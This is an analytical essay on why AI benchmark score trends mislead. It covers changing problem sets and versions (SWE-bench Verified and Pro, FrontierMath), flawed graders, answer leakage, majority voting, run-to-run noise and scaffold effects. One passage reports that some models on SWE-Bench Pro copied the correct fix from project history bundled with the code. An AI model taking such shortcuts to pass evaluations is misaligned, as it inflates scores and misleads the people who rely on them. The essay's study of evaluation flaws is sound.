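Epoch dropped 16 problems, so d/500 is 3.2%. The error reaches 3.2 points only if the model solves every problem Epoch kept and none it dropped. In practice s and r are much closer. Epoch checked a run of GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, where the model scores about 60%, and found that leaving out the 16 problems changes the score by 0.1 points. For 11 of the 16, at least one run on that leaderboard found a solution, so most are solvable.

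The 23 problems missing from OpenAI's set allow a larger error, up to 4.6 points in theory. For a model that solves 75% of the other 477, the reported score could be at most 3.5 points too high or 1.2 too low. If the model does about as well on the missing problems as on the rest, as GPT-5 mini did on the 16 missing from Epoch's set, the actual error is a small fraction of those limits. A score of 75% on 500 problems already has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. So a trend can safely mix sets of 477, 484, 489 and 500 problems, although mixing them might erase a one-point lead between two models.

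This holds only because testers dropped problems for technical reasons. If they had dropped the problems that models fail, r would be near zero and the error would be near its maximum.

Verified Mini's 50 problems were drawn at random, so their average difficulty is roughly that of the full Verified set, but each problem counts for two percentage points and the standard error is about seven. On the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, hosted at Princeton, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same agent scored 54% and 68%. Because every Mini score uses the same 50 problems, all of them are too high if those problems are a little easy, and adding them at one end of a series would change its slope.

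### The "Bash Only" mistake

A score's label can be wrong as well as incomplete. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team published new results on its "Bash Only" leaderboard, which runs every model with the same minimal scaffold. Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, at first wrote that the test covered all 2,294 original problems, but SWE-bench's page lists Bash Only under Verified, which has 500. He later added a correction and the right number of problems for each project.

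Anyone who copied the first version would have recorded Claude Opus 4.5's 76.8% as a score on the original set. The best score on that set had been 20% in August 2024, so the chart would have shown a rise of 57 points in a year and a half. Based on the rough 48% ratio, Opus 4.5 might have scored about 37% on the original problems, a rise of 17 points.

A reader could have caught this mistake from the scores alone. With 500 problems, each one is worth exactly 0.2 percentage points, so every score from a single run must end in an even digit when written to one decimal place. All 11 scores in Willison's chart do, from 76.8 down to 66.6. With 2,294 problems, about half the scores should have ended in an odd digit.

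Even the correct label doesn't show which scaffold release produced a score. SWE-bench warns that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of its Bash Only scaffold aren't necessarily comparable, because the older release reads commands from the model's text and the newer one has the model call a tool.

### Flawed tests and leaked answers

By early 2026, progress on Verified seemed to be slowing: the top score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the problems.

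OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of one particular solution. For instance, a problem from the Python tool pylint requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had assorted faults.

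The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI audited. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It is still well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated eight months earlier. They looked at 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading agents could solve, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. Both groups had to decide how much an engineer can reasonably guess from a short description, so some of the difference may come from how strict they were.

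If no model could pass the 82 problems with flawed tests, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A leading model at 80.9% would be close to that limit, and we could learn very little about the models from the slowdown. Removing the 82 problems would then raise the leading model's score to about 97%. This kind of dropping is harmful because the missing problems are the ones that models fail.

But models have since scored above 83.6%. Morph lists a self-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That leaves 25 failures on 500 problems, so the model must have solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have inferred some hidden requirements from the style of the surrounding code. Its training data may also have included the answers, since both the issues and the fixes are public.

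OpenAI had found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company thought almost impossible. For one Django problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If all 31 solutions came from leaked information, they inflated the model's score by 6.2 points, about as much as the top score had risen in six months.

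OpenAI then tested every problem in Verified for leaks. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns to find out what they could reproduce about each problem. Each model gave the human-written fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini produced the new code and its line numbers from a problem's ID alone.

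This is good evidence that leaks happened, but it doesn't show how much they affected the trend. Leaks make a slope too steep only if they help later models more than earlier ones. That seems likely, because copies and discussions of the problems have accumulated online, but OpenAI tested three recent models and no old ones, and it didn't report how many points each model gained from leaks. Its conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark is plausible but goes further than the evidence it published.

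Flawed tests and leaks therefore affect the latest scores in the series in opposite directions, and outsiders can't separate the two effects. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual problems. Without those verdicts, nobody else can rescore older models on only the sound problems.

### From Verified to Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended the public split of SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would switch to Pro as well. On a long-run chart that continues a line of Verified scores with Pro scores, AI coding ability seems to collapse and then recover very fast.

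Morph's table of self-reported scores shows the size of the drop for models with a result on both tests. These four span the range:

| Model | Verified | Pro, public | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 54.2 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 64.3 | 23.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 19.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |

When Pro came out in September 2025, the drop from Verified to Pro was far larger. The best models scored over 70% on Verified and about 23% on Pro, a gap of at least 47 points. Adding 47 points to Claude Fable 5's Pro score would put it at 127% on Verified. Converting scores to logits avoids impossible results, but the gap still varies. It is about 2.1 logits for the 2025 models and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the four in the table.

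The two tests also give very different rates of progress for nearly the same period. The top score on Verified rose 6 points in six months, while the top score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Converting the scores to logits adjusts for Verified having less room to improve, but Pro's trend is still more than five times as steep.

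Part of that steepness comes from the low starting point of 23.3%, GPT-5's score in Scale's launch results. Scale later ran GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with up to 250 turns and no cost cap, and the initial results on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page list it at 36.3%. The current leaderboard lists it at 41.8%. Starting from GPT-5's 41.8% instead of its 23.3% cuts the eight-month rise from 57 points to 38.5.

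Pro turned out to have many of Verified's faults. In July 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of the public split's 731 problems, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the full split was broken and stopped recommending Pro. A separate audit, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of problems were unsolvable. Some faults make scores too high, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

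Some models had also copied the correct fix from the project history that came with the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, for this reason, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its coding index in mid-June. OpenAI did not name a replacement. A chart that always used the recommended test would by then have used three sets of problems in less than three years.

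V2 adds a fourth, with almost the same name. Morph reports that the standard command for downloading Pro now fetches V2's 642 problems, and that researchers have to ask for "v1" to get the original 731. If V2 only removed problems, it removed 89, or 12% of the public split. A model that scored 60% on the old version would now score 68% if it had failed all 89, and 54% if it had solved them all. Finding where a given model falls in that range requires running it on both versions.

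## What happens to a mathematics series when its questions or scoring rules change?

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, has been repaired much more extensively than SWE-bench. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. A model can run Python code while it works. It submits a short program that returns its answer and gets either one point or none for each problem.

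In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked them, and Epoch released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
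| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
| Private problems used for scores | 285 | 41 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further changes as of mid-November.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the two versions but score higher across the board on version 2. A chart that continues the old line with the new scores will therefore jump. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 in March 2026. Three months later, Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Some of the 37-point and 50-point increases came from the corrections.

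### Rescaling the old scores

An analyst who wants to keep the version 1 scores can adjust them for the faulty problems. Epoch AI does this in its capabilities index for models without a version 2 score, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. If no model can score on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 is 57%, so

rescaled score = raw score / (1 − error rate)

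A raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 0.57, or about 70%. Rescaling a whole series this way also makes its slope 75% steeper.

The result depends heavily on the error rate, and Epoch AI's estimates of that rate rose. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. By October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

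| Estimate | Error rate | A raw 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| At FrontierMath's release | 7% | 43% |
| Cautious assumption, October 2025 | 10% | 44% |
| AI-assisted review, May 2026 (all tiers) | about 33% | 60% |
| After human review, June 2026 | 43% | 70% |

The formula also assumes that models never score on faulty problems. Suppose that a model solves a share s of the sound problems and gets credit for a share q of the faulty ones, and call the error rate e. Then

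rescaled score = s + q × e / (1 − e)

With an error rate of 43%, the ratio of faulty to valid problems is about 0.75. A model that gets credit for 10% of the faulty problems therefore has a rescaled score 7.5 points too high.

Some entries in the changelog support the assumption. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem. The error had lowered the scores of GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 by one problem each, or 2.1 percentage points. Epoch also found a mistake in the wording of a public problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer presumably didn't match the answer key.

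But a model can still earn the point on a faulty problem. If the wording is ambiguous, the model may guess the intended meaning, much as coding models have passed SWE-bench tests that OpenAI thought almost impossible. The changelog doesn't show how often this happened across the 147 faulty problems.

At best, rescaling estimates a model's score on the problems that didn't need correcting. Version 2 also contains the corrected problems, which make up 42% of Tiers 1–3 and could be harder or easier than the rest. When Epoch fixed the wording of a Tier 4 problem in January and reran every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved it.

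### Checking against version 2 scores

GPT-5 Pro has scores on both versions, so the rescaling can be checked directly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six of version 1's 48 private Tier 4 problems on Epoch's usual scaffold, or 12.5%, which rescales to 20.8%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies Epoch's data, lists the model's version 2 score as 19.5%, or eight of 41 problems. The rescaled score is therefore only about a percentage point too high.

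The January correction makes the match less close. If it raised GPT-5 Pro from six solved problems to seven, the rescaled score is 24.3%, nearly five points above the real one. That gap is only two problems, and chance could easily explain it. An earlier run of GPT-5 Pro in its web app also solved six problems, but only four were the same in both runs.

The rescaled scores look less plausible for stronger models. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 88%, about the same as Fable 5's 87%, the top score on version 2. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro's rescaled score is about 63%, still 25 points behind Fable 5. Rescaling removes all of the apparent gain on Tiers 1–3 but only half of it on Tier 4. Tiers 1–3 may have been too easy by then to separate the two models, but GPT-5.4 Pro may also have received credit for some faulty problems. Running GPT-5.4 Pro on version 2 would settle the question.

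### An apparent limit on progress

Errors in version 1 also affected a study of what models could eventually solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch guessed that the share solved at least once would level off below 50%. Epoch then chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none.

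Across all the runs Epoch had on file, models had solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch estimated that more runs would raise this to 70% at most. Allowing for 10% of the problems being faulty, it concluded that current models probably couldn't solve about 20%.

The 165 solved problems were 57% of the total, the same share that the later error rate implies were sound. If models never got credit for faulty problems, they had solved every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 by October 2025. For each faulty problem they did get credit for, one sound problem remained unsolved. The match may be a coincidence, but many of the problems that seemed too hard for models were probably faulty.

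Epoch had also projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. Under the assumption behind the rescaling, no model could have reached that score on version 1. On version 2, Fable 5 exceeded it by 17 points, less than three weeks before the period ended. The version used to check the forecast therefore determines whether it looks too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Budgets and failed requests

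Version 1 mixed scores from two token budgets even before the corrections. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens, but it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. If the older models would also have gained from the bigger budget, the trend is too steep. The effect was probably small for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Its score rose from 25% to 29% with the bigger budget, but it had previously run out of tokens on only 3% of problems, so at least one percentage point of the gain was probably chance.

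The rule for failed requests can matter more. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems kept failing because of API errors, and Epoch marked them wrong. The model scored 19%, but could have scored up to 25% if those requests had worked. Grok 4 had errors on eight problems and scored 2%, but could have scored up to 19% without them.

OpenAI's own FrontierMath results for o3 came from a different set of 180 problems, among other differences from Epoch's runs.

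### How other sites reuse the scores

Our World in Data, a widely used source of charts, republishes Epoch's scores for Tiers 1–3. The metadata for its *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), updated on 1 August, gives the benchmark's size as 350 problems, 300 of them in Tiers 1–3, although version 2 had reduced these numbers to 338 and 295 seven weeks earlier. The metadata also omits the fact that there are two versions.

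The series seems to contain only version 1 scores. Our World in Data last retrieved them on 11 June, the day before version 2 came out, and the newest model in the series dates from May. But readers can't tell that the ceiling for these scores is probably near 57%. The next update could cause a jump if it adds version 2 scores under the same name.

LLM Reference mixes the versions. Its Tier 4 table ranks GPT-5.5 Pro 11th among models that Epoch tested on version 2, using a score of 39.6% from April 2026. The entry doesn't record who ran the test. Rescaled, the score is 66%, which would rank the model eighth.

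The same page shows a "snapshot trend" of −23.09 points between 22 September and 17 October. This matches, to within rounding, the difference between the average score of four models listed under the first date and that of three listed under the second. One of those three, GPT-5 Pro, was a year old by then. The supposed decline only reflects which models the site added on each date.

### Versions of MATH and AIME

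Older mathematics tests have variants too. MATH has 12,500 problems from school competitions, 5,000 of them originally set aside for testing. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and kept the other 500 for testing, a set now called MATH-500. Because the 500 were chosen at random, their average difficulty should be close to the full test's. OpenAI's simple-evals lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 76.6% on the full test, while the *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) reports 74.6% for the same model on MATH-500. Chance alone could explain a gap this small on a 500-problem test.

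The full MATH test and MATH-500 aren't necessarily interchangeable for later models, because a developer who trains on the other 4,500 problems can raise a model's score on the full test much more than on MATH-500. OpenAI's table switches from the full test to MATH-500 with its o1 models.

Epoch uses MATH Level 5, the roughly 1,300 test problems in the hardest of five difficulty levels. A score on the full test is a poor guide to performance on this subset. GPT-4o's 76.6% on the full test is arithmetically consistent with any Level 5 score from about 12% upwards, although its Level 5 score is probably somewhat below 76.6%.

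AIME, a US competition for strong secondary-school students, has two papers of 15 problems each year. Some testers use one year and others combine several. Epoch uses mock AIME papers written for the training programme OTIS, which have the same format but different problems. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) gives scores for two years, with and without a Python interpreter:

| Model | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2025, with Python |
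|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| o4-mini | 93.4 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

Changing the test year changes each model's score by less than one problem. Adding Python matters more, removing 86% of o3's errors and 93% of o4-mini's. OpenAI warned against comparing the Python scores with those of models that had no tools. A chart that mixes the two could show o3 far ahead of a rival that is just as good at mathematics but was tested without tools.

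### One attempt or a majority vote

Some developers have the model solve each problem many times and count only its most common answer. This *majority vote* helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears in fewer than half of the attempts. On a problem that the model gets right 40% of the time, the vote will almost always be correct if the errors are scattered over many different answers, but almost always wrong if the model gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time.

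The gain from taking a vote over several attempts varies from model to model. DeepSeek reported that a vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME 2024 score from 9.3% to 13.4%, about 4 points, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 71.0% to 86.7%, nearly 16 points.

OpenAI published three AIME 2024 scores for o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024): 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o scored 12% with one attempt. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 is 62 points when both models get one attempt, but 81 points if the analyst uses o1's highest score.

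GPT-5's score on FrontierMath rose from 29% to 46% when a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A majority vote is a stricter rule. Someone using a model on an unsolved problem can choose its most common answer without knowing the solution, but they need a way to check the attempts to pick out a single correct one.

### Chance in small tests

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth about 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the progress claimed for small open reasoning models could come from chance and test settings. They ran the same models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random word choices. On small competition tests, single-run scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Prompts, sampling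 settings and hardware also affected the scores.

If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two equally good models, each tested once, has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Averaging ten runs per model reduces that to about 4.5 points. Many papers had claimed improvements smaller than 14 points from one or a few runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under common conditions. Most reinforcement learning methods improved scores much less than their developers had claimed, and models that did well on AIME 2024 often did less well on newer problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave more consistent gains. This fits Wang and Heckel's 2026 study, in which the only model that kept its lead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had been trained on a stronger model's output.

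Repeated runs average out luck but don't correct mistakes in the questions or graders. Those mistakes can affect scores more than anything Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of three physics benchmarks built from public sources. Of the 152 cases examined, the auditors blamed the benchmark or grader for 148 and the model for four. On two of the benchmarks, most of the faults were in rule-based graders. After the auditors removed flawed questions and fixed the grading, average accuracy over four attempts rose by 46 points.

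Auditors who check only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, because they miss wrong answers that the grader accepted. Even so, a gain of 46 points is too large to dismiss. The physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam had similar problems. Correcting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%, widening the gap between the models from 0.3 to 3 points.

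## How much does the agent scaffold change a model's score?

Changing the agent scaffold can change a score as much as changing the model. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests many models as agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified Mini with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose one. Both runs used the same problems and scoring rule.

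Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months earlier, scores 50% and 26%. The apparent progress between the two models therefore depends on which scores an analyst copies:

| Scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apparent change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | SWE-Agent | +18 |
| General-purpose | General-purpose | +8 |
| General-purpose | SWE-Agent | +42 |
| SWE-Agent | General-purpose | −16 |

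With only 50 problems, chance could shift each of these figures by several points, but it can't explain a range from −16 to +42.

### How a scaffold affects the score

An agent works in a loop. The scaffold puts together the text the model reads, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to its record and repeats the process until a rule ends the run. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a scaffold as three procedures: one builds the text, one executes the action and updates the record, and one checks whether to stop.

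The scaffold's tools limit what the model can do, since a model without web access can't look anything up. How the scaffold presents the tools matters too. Some scaffolds save space by hiding tools behind a search function, which the model must use to find them. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold with parts they could switch off one at a time, and found that hiding the tools could increase token use or lower accuracy.

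A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long tasks the scaffold has to drop or summarise older material. If it drops something the model still needs, the model may repeat work or answer without the evidence. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models answer questions about patient histories that don't fit in the context window. The open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B answered 49% of the questions correctly with a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% with OpenAI's Codex. Those two scaffolds differ in many ways, so memory handling may not explain the whole gap.

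Many scaffolds also make the model write a plan or check its work. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, searched the logs of three benchmarks for agents that checked their work, for example by writing tests. Those agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and agents may check their work more often on tasks that are already going well.

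A scaffold can do the hard part of a task for the model. In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records page by page from an unreliable server, remove duplicates and submit the result. The original scaffold handled the retries, paging, duplicates and submission automatically. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 with this scaffold, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty because it rewarded well-formatted reports without checking the records. After the researchers left the decisions to the model and checked its records against the true ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change separated the models on its own. The original setup would have shown a flat trend however fast the models improved.

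Stopping rules affect scores because an agent that runs out of time before submitting an answer usually gets no credit. Wang and colleagues found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions they all answered.

Some score differences between scaffolds come from bugs. When OpenAI removed a setting from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several scaffolds stopped working with those models until Kapoor and colleagues repaired them. They also had to throw out all their results from one customer-service scaffold because its prompt contained examples from the test.

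### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 attempts costing about $40,000. Earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so their results were little help for comparing models.

On some benchmarks, researchers compared a scaffold made for the benchmark with a general-purpose one they had written. SWE-Agent beat the general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini. CORE-Agent beat it in nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computational results of published papers.

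The *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard now has scores from two scaffolds for 15 model configurations. These six show how much the gap varies:

| Model | Higher score (%) | Lower score (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low effort) | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| o3 (medium) | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 46 | 12 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 2 | 22 |
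| Claude Opus 4.1 (high) | 54 | 46 | 8 |

Most entries are single runs, so the 8-point gap for Claude Opus 4.1 could be chance. But the gap averages 44 points for the five OpenAI configurations and 23 for the seven Claude ones. A chart that switched from SWE-Agent to the general-purpose scaffold would show OpenAI falling far behind Anthropic. o3's score of 0% looks more like an incompatibility than a lack of coding skill, but a table of scores wouldn't explain that.

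Unlike SWE-Agent, some specialised scaffolds do worse than a general-purpose one. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% on it with the general-purpose scaffold and 30.9% with Open Deep Research, a web research scaffold that also cost two and a half times as much to run.

These models date from 2025, and the gaps on coding tests may be smaller now. Vals AI ran recent models on the full SWE-bench Verified with the simple mini-SWE-agent scaffold, and in September 2026 the top three scored between 96% and 97%. A better scaffold could add at most four points to those scores. Harder tests still leave plenty of room for a scaffold to raise scores.

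### Do better models depend less on the scaffold?

If stronger models needed less help from their scaffolds, mixing scaffolds would distort recent trends less than old ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted this pattern in advance and tested it on five models. Each model attempted 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
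- Planner-Actor-Rater, which divides planning, acting and reviewing between three roles;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan before it gets any tools.

The largest gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions (GAIA's Level 2). It scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct.

That figure depends on how Starace treated missing runs. Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 runs finished, mostly because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. The table gives the Level 2 gaps both with failed runs counted as wrong answers and with the runs affected by this error left out.

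| Model | Gap with failed runs counted as wrong | Gap without the affected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Leaving out the missing runs is fair only if they would have succeeded about as often as the others. The error occurred when a model fetched a web page, so the missing runs aren't a random sample. The true gap for Opus lies between 14 points, if all its missing runs would have failed, and a little over 30, if all would have succeeded.

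The scaffolds also had different tools, contrary to Starace's original plan. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's headline 28-point gap is between ReAct and a scaffold with different tools, so the tools could account for much of it. Opus did about equally well with the two scaffolds that shared the same tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides cleaner evidence that the scaffold itself affects scores. On the easier questions, it scored only 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools.

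Among the three Claude models, the gap shrank with capability on the easier questions, as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. But GPT-5.5, another leading model, had the smallest gap on those questions, so the results don't show that the gap grows with capability either. Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, though people usually leave it on for hard tasks.

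The experiment does show that we can't assume scaffold effects fade as models improve. Testers also rarely put equal effort into tuning the scaffold for each model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often affects scores more than the choice among models of similar ability.

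To test a claim like this, researchers run every model with every scaffold and split each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between a model's average score across all scaffolds and the overall average, and the scaffold effect is defined the same way for a scaffold. The interaction is how far a particular pairing's score is from the overall average plus those two effects. If every model has run with every scaffold equally often, the squared effects add up to the total variation in the scores, so each part can be expressed as a percentage of that total.

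Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries, checks or context trimming. The improved scaffold trimmed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
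| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moves scores by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model. On average, the variance across scaffolds is 7.8 times the variance across models. The scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variation in scores and the model for 3%, and the rest comes from noise and the interaction between the two.

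This is good evidence that the full scaffold beats the minimal one. The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative, because it follows largely from the choice of models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, then built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. If they had added a fourth model that scored about nine points below the others' average with every scaffold, the variance across models would have equaled the variance across scaffolds. If the fourth model had scored 20 points below, the variance across models would have been about four times as large.

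The evidence that scaffolds change how models rank is also weak. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three scaffolds. But two of those reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold, which is a single attempt out of 200.

Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell agents or software for building them. Morph reports that Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-Bench Pro when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. LangChain reports a rise from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after it changed its scaffold, and Vercel reports going from 80% to 100% on its own tasks by cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two. Companies have little reason to publish scaffold changes that did nothing, so these results show how large the gains can be but may overstate the typical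 gain.

Zhang and colleagues also cite gaps of 34 to 48 points between two scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which they call much larger than the spread between models with either scaffold. But on the current leaderboard, scores with SWE-Agent alone range from 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort to 24% or lower, a spread at least as large as the biggest scaffold gap.

### Why the studies disagree

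By contrast, *General Agent Evaluation* (Bandel et al., 2026) tested five agents with three models on six benchmarks and found that the choice of model explained 85 times as much variance as the choice of agent.

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 with similar scores | 3, from bare to elaborate | Scaffold variance 7.8 times model variance |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 | Mostly one specialised and one general per benchmark | Scaffolds explain more at a given price |
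| Wang and colleagues | 5 open-weight | 5 released products | Scaffold and interaction explain about a quarter |
| *General Agent Evaluation* | 3 leading closed models | 5 general-purpose agents | Model variance 85 times agent variance |

The second row comes from Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, who analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

The 15 pairs of scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini fall between these extremes. If SWE-Agent has the higher score in each pair, as it nearly always does, the model accounts for about 48% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 42%.

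Part of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds were compared. A study finds a large scaffold effect when it compares a bare scaffold with an elaborate one, or includes one that barely works with some models. According to Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data*, Bandel and colleagues compared Claude Code, two other agent frameworks and two versions of ReAct, none of them tuned to a benchmark. These are all reasonable general-purpose agents, so they probably differ less than Zhang and colleagues' minimal and full versions do.

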